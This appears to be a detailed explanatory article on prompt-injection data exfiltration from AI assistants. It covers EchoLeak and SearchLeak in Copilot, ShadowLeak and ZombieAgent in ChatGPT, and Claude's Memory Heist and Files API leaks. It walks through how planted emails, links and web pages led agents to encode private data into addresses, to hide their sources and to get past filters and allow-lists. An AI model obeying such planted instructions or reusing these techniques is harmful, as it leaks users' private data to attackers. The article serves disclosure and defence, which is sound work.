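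Counting repeated markers can overstate an attack's success, because a model may quote a marker while refusing to use it. Sinha and Chavan therefore also applied a stricter test. With the classifier running and the content hidden in both places, the model repeated the false grade without a warning in 81.6% of trials. It put a planted marker near the start of its answer, as the attacker wanted, in only 28.8%.

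The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the models could read the fragments without a long computation. A filter could have learned to recognise the fragments too, but the researchers had trained their classifiers only on hostile examples in prose, to test whether the classifiers would recognise the same content in another form.

Sinha and Chavan say their construction can be patched. In a smaller follow-up test, they added a check for the format of the technical listing, which cut the attack's success rate from 95.6% to zero while the model still completed all its legitimate tasks. Checking whether the numbers form a valid pattern of the expected kind also exposes the hidden content. Both fixes are specific to this construction. For a more general defence, they recommend checking numerical input before the program converts it, and forbidding converted sections that the user's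 task doesn't require. They don't claim that commercial systems use their exact conversion step.

### What filters do well

In the same experiment, the classifier cut the success rate from 92.7% to zero when the hostile content was in plain text. It used a simple statistical method based on words and short phrases, which takes very little compute compared with a large language model.

The classifier had an unusual advantage, however, because the researchers had trained it on the very text it had to find. They also tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a ready-made filter for planted instructions, and it caught none of the attacks, even in plain text. Prompt Guard 2 mainly targets commands to ignore earlier instructions, while the planted content was worded like ordinary report fields. Sinha and Chavan think the filter wasn't designed for this kind of attack, and they warn against concluding that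 such filters are useless in general.

Ready-made filters can miss well-known attacks too. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 published jailbreak prompts through two filters. Llama Guard 2 stopped about 66% of them, and the smaller ShieldGemma stopped about 21%. Both are small, older filters, and newer ones may do better.

Even a filter that misses a third of known attacks keeps the rest from reaching the model, and its owner can update it quickly when a new attack becomes public. Most of the planted text that Google found on the public web was crude, and an inexpensive filter is a sensible defence against text like that. A filter is much less effective against an attacker who can test an email against it before sending the email to Anna.

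## Microsoft 365 Copilot: answers that made the browser send data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant much like Anna's, but with access to more data. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, puts whatever looks relevant in a language model's context, and has the model write the answer. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone outside can email them.

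In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send private data to a stranger. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the start-up's researchers had spent about three months reverse-engineering the product. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attack got past Copilot's input filter, output filter and content security policy.

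### EchoLeak, safeguard by safeguard

Microsoft's input filter used classifiers meant to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. Aim's Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the researchers got past it easily by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning an AI. Such a classifier works only if planted instructions look different from ordinary correspondence, but office email is full of requests, and a request to a colleague can read just like a request to a machine. Ravia adds that good examples of real attacks for training a classifier are scarce, and calls such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

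The email also had to get into the context. Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to a question, so the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many common workplace topics. Aim calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but the employee did have to ask Copilot something. Goldman describes Copilot as reading email in the background, whereas in the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the hostile email enters the context when the user asks a question.

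Once there, the email could lead the model to write a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites from the answer before the employee saw it. It recognised the usual Markdown form, in which the address directly follows the link text, but missed another form that Markdown allows, in which the address stands on a separate line like a footnote. The program that displayed the answer handled both forms, so the link appeared on the page and worked. The filter also missed pictures written this way, and the browser requests pictures without a click. Microsoft could have avoided this mismatch by checking addresses after converting the Markdown into a page, when both forms look the same.

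The browser then checked the picture request against Copilot's content security policy, the list of sites from which it may load images, and refused to contact the researchers' server. The version of the list that Ravia published has 29 different entries, mostly for Microsoft's own services, and 11 of them are wildcards that allow every site under a domain. Such a list prevents leaks only if none of the permitted sites passes on the data it receives.

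Some permitted sites did pass the data on. The researchers first found a SharePoint function that fetches material from other websites to include in a page. It could send the data out only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a Teams function that previews web addresses and required no such invitation. The policy allowed the browser to send a request to Teams, whose server then fetched the outside address given in the request. That address contained the private data. The policy could not block this fetch because it controls only the browser's requests, not those made by Microsoft's servers.

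The attack worked because the server at the Teams address made the second request itself. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the address an open redirect, meaning one that sends the browser on to another site. But a redirect would not have been enough, because the browser checks the policy again before following one.

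Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. But this safeguard depended on the same model that the email had already manipulated. The researchers included a request not to mention the email, and Copilot left it out.

### Repair and severity

Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final repair to the same month. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim withheld its findings until the repair was complete, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June, five months after the report. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very slow for such a flaw. He said this was partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to find and brief the right teams at Microsoft.

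Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's advisory listed no exploitation. Aim knew of none either. Microsoft was in a good position to check, since stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but outsiders cannot verify its claim.

Aim has published conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. The shorter Aim Security page *EchoLeak* says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. If they can, that setting would have kept the hostile message out of the context, but it would also have stopped Copilot from summarising messages from suppliers and clients.

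Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that combines ratings for how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it can do. The US National Vulnerability Database later added its own rating, which Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists as 7.5. The change history in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft's rating included an attacker's ability to reach beyond the vulnerable component and make limited changes to data, while the database's rating included neither. Both ratings included an attacker's ability to read highly confidential data without any action by the user.

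Reddy and Gujral recommend several defences, including tighter security policies and a strict separation of outside text from trusted text in the context. They write that this separation could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest, as one method, putting tags around external content and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. This is close to delimiting, the weakest form of Spotlighting, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues give little reason to expect that it would have stopped EchoLeak.

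### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis showed that data could leave Copilot by a similar route. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds emails, meetings and files across a company. The attack starts with a link instead of an email.

The search page accepts a query in its web address, so a link can open the page with a search already entered. Copilot treated the query as an instruction and carried it out as soon as the page opened. Anyone can write such a link and send it to someone else, but Microsoft had assumed that the user wrote the query, so the model received the attacker's instruction as the user's own request. Marking or encoding outside documents would not have helped, because the attack used none. Mail filters that look for suspicious domains were also unlikely to flag the link, since it led to a real Microsoft site.

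Microsoft's software guarded against dangerous markup in Copilot's answers by labelling the output as computer code, which makes a browser show markup as plain characters instead of acting on it. But the software applied the label only after Copilot had finished writing, and Copilot, like most chat products, displays an answer while the model is still generating it. When an unfinished answer contained markup for a picture, the browser requested the picture. The label then turned the markup into harmless text, but the request had already gone out.

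The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's own server, so Varonis used Bing, which the policy allowed. Bing can search for pictures similar to a given one, and its servers fetch that picture from whatever address they receive. The browser sent Bing an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen text, and Bing then requested that address.

In its demonstration, Varonis extracted the subject line of an email. Subject lines sometimes contain one-time security codes, which an attacker could use within minutes. Varonis says the attack could also have reached message contents, calendar entries and company files, since Copilot can read whatever the user can.

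Microsoft published its advisory for the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June under the number CVE-2026-42824. It states that Microsoft had already fixed the problem and knew of no exploitation. Varonis published its account on 15 June.

### Two scores for SearchLeak

Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5, and the US database scored it at 7.5. According to the change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), the scores differ only because Microsoft recorded that the attack requires an action by the user and the database recorded that it does not.

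The CVSS formula adds an exploitability score to an impact score. One factor in the exploitability score is 0.85 if the attack requires no action from the user and 0.62 if it requires some. For SearchLeak, the sum is about 7.48 with the first value and 6.43 with the second, which the formula rounds up to 7.5 and 6.5.

Microsoft's rating fits the published attack better, because nothing happens until the victim clicks the link. The database added its rating on 8 June, a week before Varonis explained how the attack worked. Microsoft's rating included the click, but its one-sentence description did not mention it, and the change history records no reason for the database's different rating. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* says that the database also gave 6.5, but the change history contradicts this, and *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could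 Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports both scores.

SearchLeak has a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium, but Microsoft labelled it "Critical" on its own severity scale. The database's scores are also a poor guide to how the attacks differ. EchoLeak and SearchLeak have identical ratings in every field, although only SearchLeak needed a click.

### What recurred

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
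|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | An outsider's email | A link written by an outsider |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click the link |
| Why cleaning the answer failed | It missed a second way of writing links and pictures | It ran after the browser had requested the picture |
| Permitted service that fetched the outside address | Teams | Bing |
| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
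| US database's score | 7.5 | 7.5 |

After EchoLeak, Microsoft began to strip footnote-style links and embedded pictures from content that came from outside, according to Reddy and Gujral. It also reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. These changes addressed how EchoLeak got in, but not SearchLeak, in which the instruction came through the search page and the model itself put the picture in its answer.

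Data could still leave through a service on the allow-list. The list that Ravia published in 2025 already had a wildcard entry for Bing, and Varonis found Bing still on it a year later. Microsoft, or anyone else who had read about the Teams function, could have checked the remaining entries for another service that fetches outside addresses.

Varonis had already used a link to get instructions into the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt. It reported that flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. Varonis writes that it was surprised when the technique also worked on the business product. In August 2026, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another link that made consumer Copilot run an attacker's prompt. This time the data left through Copilot's ability to open web pages. Microsoft released a fix eight months after Varonis reported the flaw, and Varonis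 had seen no misuse.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak each relied on a Microsoft domain that deserved some trust. No attacker controlled Teams or Bing, and neither would have served a malicious picture. But a content security policy in effect permits everything a listed site can do, and large sites have many functions. Bing, for example, displays pictures but also fetches pages for anyone who asks. The people who maintain Copilot's allow-list may not know about every function that other teams have built under a listed domain, or learn when a team adds one.

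Varonis advises companies to review their allow-lists for domains that fetch addresses supplied by users. This check would have found the problem in Teams and Bing, but it would not find every such problem. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes two other products whose allow-lists let data out. The email program Superhuman allowed pictures from the domain that hosts Google Forms, where anyone can set up a form. A picture request could submit data to an attacker's form, which stored it. Salesforce's policy still listed a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and collected the data there.

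Allowing one host that only serves static images, instead of a whole domain that includes a search engine, would reduce the risk. A narrower list takes more work to maintain, and some images will fail to load when a service moves to another host.

### Was EchoLeak the first?

Ravia calls EchoLeak the "first known zero-click AI vulnerability" and "the first practical attack on an LLM application" that criminals could use. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system.

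But researchers had reported leaks through pictures, which had never needed a click, in other products since 2023. In February 2024, *Exploiting HuggingFace’s Assistants to Extract Users’ Data* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024) described using pictures to collect email addresses from users of a chat service run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By June 2024, Willison had listed several affected products, including ChatGPT and Google Bard. He therefore calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He also rejects Aim's new term for it, "LLM scope violation", which means that untrusted text makes a model use private data from elsewhere in its context. In his view, prompt injection has always worked this way.

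Aim's narrower claim is easier to defend. Ravia writes that in earlier attacks, the user had to point the chatbot at a hostile document or page, or the attacker could extract only very restricted data. Dror and Lanyado's attack, for instance, worked only on people who chose to use a malicious assistant. EchoLeak needed only an unsolicited email and an ordinary question from the user, and it could take anything in Copilot's context. It also defeated several safeguards in a widely used business product, while many of the products attacked earlier had allowed pictures from any site. EchoLeak was not the first practical attack, but it may well have been the first publicly known one to combine all of these features.

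Reddy and Gujral also contrast EchoLeak with earlier attacks, which they say were largely considered theoretical, "with no confirmed real-world breaches". EchoLeak was also theoretical by that standard, because although researchers demonstrated it on a real product, nobody is known to have stolen anything with it.

### The same channel in other products

A year after EchoLeak, some products still lacked the basic protection that Aim had to bypass. The security company PromptArmor found that HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat app, displayed pictures from any outside site. *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* describes a test in which a user uploads a confidential financial document and adds a web page of customer reviews to the same chat. Hidden text on the page leads the model to include a one-pixel-wide picture whose address contains the revenue and cost figures. PromptArmor reported the flaw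 on 1 December 2025 and published it after receiving no reply. It recommended a content security policy, or a warning that shows the full address before the picture loads. Dror and Lanyado had demonstrated a leak through pictures in the same company's chat service almost two years earlier.

Many people now talk to AI agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When someone posts a link, these apps immediately fetch the page to show a preview with its title and a thumbnail, much as a browser loads an image without a click. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this preview request carries the same data as a click. If a planted instruction makes an agent post a link with private data in the address, the data leaves before the user has read the message. OpenClaw, a popular agent, was vulnerable to this with its default Telegram settings, although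 users could turn previews off. The agent's maker and the app's maker each control only part of this process, and PromptArmor wants messaging apps to offer preview settings for individual chats and agent developers to use them.

Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks, asks for approval before it sends an email or a Teams message, unless the message goes to the user's own account. Such a message can leak data even though only the user receives it, because it can contain pictures from outside sites, which the app requests when the user opens the message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this leak with a skill, a file of instructions that users can download and add to the agent. Five hostile lines in an 81-line skill made the agent collect download links that work for anyone who has them and put the links into picture addresses.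 An attacker who received the links could download the files.

The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. It also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer model than the GPT-4 behind Copilot at the time of EchoLeak. Opus 4.7 searched for recent documents more thoroughly than the default setting did, so it leaked more of them. PromptArmor treated the problem as a risk in the product's design and published it to warn users.

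PromptArmor separately reported a bug in the sandbox, the closed environment in which Cowork runs code without direct access to the internet. A Microsoft service outside the sandbox copied files in and out, and it would fetch any web address that code in the sandbox gave it. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, Microsoft received the report on 24 June 2026, nine days after Varonis described the same weakness in Bing, and confirmed a fix on 19 August.

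## ChatGPT and Claude: rules on which web addresses a model may open

Copilot's leaks through pictures began with a request from the employee's browser. ChatGPT and Claude can also open web pages through servers that OpenAI and Anthropic control. A browser's content security policy doesn't cover those requests, so both companies had to write their own rules about which addresses the model may open. In 2025 and 2026, researchers got data out despite several versions of these rules.

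### Why reading a page also sends data

To read a web page, a program sends the server a GET request for the content at the page's address. Programs usually submit data, such as a completed form, with a POST request instead. A browsing tool limited to GET requests therefore looks read-only.

A server has to receive an address to know what to return, and ordinary websites put text in addresses. If Anna searches a supplier's site for "tower crane", her browser will probably request an address that ends with those words. A model can therefore leak data by opening a page whose address contains that data, just as a browser can by loading a picture. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) treats the two as one problem.

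### Early fixes and ShadowLeak

Security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data without the user clicking anything. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI had no reward programme for such reports at the time and showed little interest in fixing the problem. Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat and blocked images with a content security policy in May 2023.

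In December 2023, OpenAI added a check called url_safe to decide whether an image address was safe, but it did not explain how the check worked. Rehberger worked out parts of the process, found ways around it and presented some of them at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024. ChatGPT's apps for macOS and iOS did not have the check.

In 2025 the security company Radware found no comparable restriction on pages that ChatGPT opens itself. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. In the test, the attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and the user later asked for research on the day's emails. The agent found an employee's name and home address in another message and opened a web address that contained them, without showing anything on the user's screen.

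At first, the model treated direct requests to send personal data as malicious, and it sometimes searched the web for a suspicious address instead of opening it. These restrictions did not work every time, so an agent that kept trying could get past them. The agent would not put readable personal data in an address, but it would include the data once encoded. Radware believes the software that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string. The final version of the attack succeeded in every repeated test.

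All of these obstacles depended on the email, the address or the data looking suspicious. No fixed rule limited where the agent could send a request. The user's employer could not add such a rule either, because the request went from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's without passing through the employer's network.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

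### ZombieAgent

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them. This blocked ShadowLeak, in which the agent had to add the stolen data to the attacker's address. It also prevented some ordinary uses, such as searching a supplier's site by adding the search terms to its address.

On 26 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had acknowledged the first flaw, Radware reported a way around the restriction. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which the hostile email supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for a single character. ChatGPT opened the ones that spelled out the private data, and it followed the rule because it did not change any address. Since the attacker had written the addresses, they could work out the data from the requests that arrived.

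The restriction failed because it controlled whether ChatGPT could change an address but not who had supplied it. The news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* blames OpenAI for not forbidding ChatGPT to add a single letter to an address. According to Radware, ChatGPT added nothing, so such a ban would have made no difference.

ZombieAgent also got around a safeguard against attacks that persist across chats. ChatGPT's Memory feature stores information about the user for later conversations, and connectors link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using Memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, and from opening an attacker's addresses from Memory. But ChatGPT could still read Memory first and use a connector afterwards. If the user shared a hostile file once, the file could add an instruction to Memory that sent ChatGPT back to the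 attacker's email in every later chat.

Radware also had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the inbox, so that the attacker's server could send the same hostile message to each address. Greshake and colleagues had raised the possibility of a worm that spreads this way in 2023.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January. The fix stopped ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless the links met certain conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index.

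### OpenAI's rule on public addresses

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI explained the general rule behind this kind of fix. An agent may open an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already found it on the public web. A crawler is a program that collects addresses by scanning public pages, as a search engine does. The crawler OpenAI relies on has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has already found is unlikely to contain anything from Anna's conversation.

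Before the agent opens an address, the software looks for a match in the crawler's index. A supplier's public price list would probably be there, but the same address with Anna's contract price added to the end would not, because nobody has published it. If there is no match, the software either tells the agent to try another website or asks the user, showing the address and warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

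OpenAI gave two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites, which would be simpler. Many reputable sites have redirects, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A strict list would also block much of the web and produce frequent warnings, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them without thinking.

Checking the whole address protects against redirects better than checking only the site's name. A public address may still redirect to a hostile site, but if the agent has added nothing to the address, it contains no private data to pass on. The same check should have stopped the requests that carried data out of Copilot through Teams and Bing, because a crawler would not have seen an address containing the victim's data.

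OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It does not claim that a public page is trustworthy or free of hostile instructions. A planted instruction can still make the agent write a misleading answer or misuse another tool. Other safeguards have to prevent leaks by other routes. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel*, for example, describes a leak through the environment in which ChatGPT runs code.

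The main drawback for users is that many useful addresses are new or private. If a supplier creates a web page with a quotation for Anna, no crawler should find it, so her assistant would have to ignore the link or ask her about it. Links like this are common in email. OpenAI's objection to frequent warnings therefore applies to its own rule too, though less strongly if most of the pages people want are public.

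The warning also relies on Anna's judgement. She might notice her contract price in an address, but she could not read it if the model had encoded it, as in ShadowLeak. An address like those in ZombieAgent would look even less suspicious, because each contained only one character of the stolen text. OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, an optional stricter setting.

### Rehberger's assessment

OpenAI described the technical details in the paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger, who had spent nearly three years on the problem, called the new rule a significant improvement but not a complete solution.

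An agent that may open only public addresses can still leak private data, because its choice of which address to open can depend on that data. Embrace The Red described this weakness in 2023, ZombieAgent later used it, and OpenAI acknowledges it in the paper. The attacker now needs addresses that the crawler has already indexed, but anyone with a fairly large website has plenty of those.

Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, or keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no request. Either measure would make a long message harder to send, since most text repeats letters. Some data could still get out, and Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already used either measure.

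Addresses that users type themselves are another exception. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats an address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of the chat, so Anna can paste in her private quotation link without a warning. But if she pastes in a whole email, ChatGPT might also treat any links in it as safe.

Finally, Rehberger worries that OpenAI may not apply the rule everywhere. A developer who builds a new feature may not know the check exists, and the earlier check was missing from the macOS and iOS apps.

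### Claude's rule for fetching pages

Anthropic's tool for opening web pages, web_fetch, restricts addresses based on where they appeared in the conversation. A crawler does not need to have seen them. When Anthropic released the tool for developers in September 2025, its documentation said that Claude could not open addresses it had made up. An address had to come from the user, a search, a page Claude had already fetched, or the results of some of the developer's own tools.

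The software enforces this restriction, so Claude cannot bypass it even if an email persuades it to try. In *Claude API*, Willison (2025) considered the ban on made-up addresses the most protective part of the rule, because attackers commonly tell a model to build an address out of private data. He tested Claude's consumer app and found that it had the same restriction.

Willison was less happy with the sources of links that the rule allowed. Many developers put emails or documents into the part of the context reserved for the user's message, so the software treats an attacker's links in them as if the user had supplied them. Developers can also restrict web_fetch to a list of allowed sites. Willison considered this a much stronger safeguard, provided that none of the listed sites can pass data on, which he noted is hard to ensure.

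Anthropic warned that some risk remained and recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Few people could follow that advice in the consumer app, where Claude's memory may hold a great deal about the user.

### The Memory Heist

Ayush Paul, a developer, tested whether a website could extract that memory using only Claude's normal browsing, with no experimental settings. Paul (2026) explains in *The Memory Heist* that Claude receives a short summary of the user's recent conversations at the start of every chat and can also search the full history.

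Paul first asked Claude to open an address on a test site with the user's name added to the end. The software blocked the request, as Anthropic had intended. But Claude could still follow links on a page it had already opened, so the owner of a hostile site could add to the addresses Claude was permitted to open by linking to them from such a page.

Paul's site offered a link for each letter, and every page led to another set of links. Claude spelled out the user's details one letter at a time by following these links, and the site's server recorded each request. The rule allowed every address because each had appeared as a link on the previous page.

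Simple planted instructions did not reliably get Claude to do this, so Paul gave the site a plausible reason for requesting the information. The site showed the hostile page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for a person to notice. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reports that Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Paul also mentions answers to security questions, presumably meaning the home city, since the server log in the post shows only these three details.

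The software had followed its rule correctly, but the rule had a gap. Anthropic's documentation had listed fetched pages as a permitted source of addresses ten months earlier. ZombieAgent had also shown in January that ready-made addresses can carry data out. Anthropic paid Paul no reward because, according to Willison, it said it had already found the problem internally. If so, it knew about the gap while Claude was still following such links.

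Anthropic then removed web_fetch's ability to follow links on the pages it fetches. This makes Claude less useful for tasks that require information from several pages. If Anna asks for the cheapest crane in an online catalogue, Claude can read the page she names but cannot follow a link to the next one. She has to supply each address herself, or Claude has to find the pages through a search.

A less drastic option would be to let Claude follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation. *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb's blog post about Paul's attack, suggests this as a compromise that requires one extra confirmation from the user. The rule would keep a link in an email or a search result from starting a chain of requests, but it would not protect someone who asks Claude to visit a hostile site.

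### How much a choice reveals

ZombieAgent and the Memory Heist both worked because an agent's choice conveys information, even when every option is harmless. Suppose an agent may open either of two public pages on the same site, and a hostile instruction tells it to open the first if Anna's firm plans to bid for a contract and the second if it doesn't. The site's owner sees which page the agent requests and learns whether the firm plans to bid, although neither address contains private data.

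In information theory, an observer who sees which of *N* equally likely options someone chose learns log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A choice between two pages therefore conveys one bit. Paul's pages had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each choice could convey up to about 4.75 bits. dyb estimates that the whole attack took about 30 choices, for a total of roughly 143 bits. This small amount of data was enough to leak a name, an employer and a city.

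Computer scientists call this a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. dyb traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Butler Lampson. Address rules can narrow the channel by allowing fewer addresses or fewer requests, but they cannot close it as long as private data can influence which pages the agent opens and an attacker can see the requests. The timing of requests, or whether one arrives at all, can also convey information.

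Narrowing the channel still helps a lot. An attacker who needs a separate request for every letter can steal a password or a contract price, but would struggle to copy Anna's mailbox. Dozens of similar requests to one site are also easier to detect than a single request. dyb proposes watching for such patterns, but concedes that an agent reading a long manual page by page could trigger the same alert.

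### An attacker's account on a permitted service

Claude can also run code, and in October 2025 Rehberger found that this feature offered a much wider channel for leaking data. The code runs in a sandbox that could, by default, reach only a short list of approved sites. Anthropic labelled this setting "Package managers only", after the services from which programmers download ready-made software. But Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* points out that the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own service for developers.

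Anyone can open an account on that service and upload files through its Files API. The service decides which account receives a file by checking the key, a kind of password, sent with the request. In Rehberger's demonstration, a hostile document made Claude save the user's latest conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's key. The file went to an approved address and ended up in the attacker's account.

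Claude refused many versions of the document, but not all. When it complied, the network rule did not block the upload. A single upload could contain up to 30 megabytes, more than a million times the amount dyb estimated for the Memory Heist.

Superhuman's allow-list had the same weakness with Google Forms. Both lists limited which companies' services could receive data, but not whose accounts. Rehberger recommended that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Most users would lose nothing, since they have no reason to upload files to a stranger's account.

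Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, saying it concerned the safety of the model and fell outside its programme for security flaws. Five days later, Anthropic said that this had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope.

Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to third parties. It advised users to watch Claude while it worked and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Having to watch Claude removes much of the benefit of delegating a task, and a user who looks away may miss the upload. Users could also switch off network access, but then Claude's code could not download the software packages that many tasks require. Allowing only individually chosen sites would keep some of those downloads possible. However, Rehberger warned that other sites on Anthropic's default list might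 let data out in the same way.

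## Programs and other models that act on generated text

The address rules in ChatGPT and Claude apply only when software uses generated text to open web pages. Software may also run the text as a database command, insert it into a page or pass it to another model. If Anna's assistant could also answer questions using her firm's purchasing database, no rule about web addresses would stop it from deleting an order.

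OWASP's category of improper output handling covers programs that act on a model's text without checking it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, catalogue eight flaws that can arise this way, all familiar from ordinary websites. They argue that the model usually gives outsiders a new way to reach a flaw rather than creating it. Five come from published cases. The researchers constructed the other three by analogy, so the catalogue doesn't show how common any of them is.

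### How text turns into an action

A database assistant translates a plain-language question into SQL, the language of most databases, and other software runs the query. In one experiment that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian discuss, that software used an account with full access to every table. A visitor to the public website could ask in ordinary English for the list of users and get it. The model had translated the request correctly, but the system ran the visitor's query with an administrator's rights.

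Web pages mix text with code, and a browser runs any code it recognises. A site that displays outside text therefore has to escape it by replacing characters such as angle brackets with sequences that the browser shows as plain characters. In 2024 Johann Rehberger found that DeepSeek's chat page did not escape the model's replies, so code in a reply ran in the user's browser and could read the token that kept the user logged in.

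A template engine fills in the blanks in a standard document, such as the customer's name in a letter. Many engines also evaluate short expressions inside the template. One application passed the model's whole reply to the engine Jinja2 as a template, instead of as text to fill a blank, so an expression in the reply could run commands on the server.

A server that fetches any address the model names may reach internal services that trust every request from inside the company, and it may also send data out. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes such a leak in Rovo, Atlassian's agent for working with a company's task lists and documents. Rovo's tool for opening pages accepted addresses that the model had built. OpenAI and Anthropic had already restricted such addresses in their own products. Switching off web search for the whole organisation didn't help,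 because the page-opening tool stayed on. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and published it more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

### Why a filter on the user's input misses the danger

Websites have long checked visitors' input for fragments of SQL or page code. When visitors reach the database through a model, those fragments may not exist until the model writes them. For example, the visitor who asked for the list of users typed no SQL. In the DeepSeek case, the code arrived in Base64, the encoding that Spotlighting uses as a defence, and became dangerous only when the model decoded it.

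A harmful command can come from a file even when the user's request is innocent. The security company Snyk examined a connector that lets coding assistants run commands on Amazon's cloud service. A developer might ask the assistant to list some storage folders while a file in the project contains an instruction planted by an attacker. The model then adds the attacker's command to the one the developer needs, and the connector runs both. A filter on the developer's request would not catch this, because the request itself is harmless.

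Other requests are harmful only because of who makes them. One company's public chatbot looked up any order number that a visitor mentioned and returned the buyer's email address and delivery details. The numbers followed a simple pattern, so a visitor could guess other people's. Customers routinely ask about orders, and no filter could tell from the wording whether an order belonged to the person asking. The software had to check this against the company's records.

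Several of these dangers are easier to recognise in the output than in the input. A program can parse an SQL query and check whether it deletes anything, whereas nobody can list every way to ask for a deletion in English.

### A test with a ticket assistant

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested one of the eight flaws, the server that fetches any address. Their test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts, and its model has a single tool, which fetches any address it is given. The tool can reach an administrative service on the same machine that outsiders cannot reach directly. That service can list and delete users.

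In four of the attacks, the attacker typed instructions into the chat to find out which internal services were running, read user records, change data, or change data through an address that returns an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker left the instructions in a concert review, and an ordinary user later asked about that concert. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded with each model in April 2026.

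| Model | Find services | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
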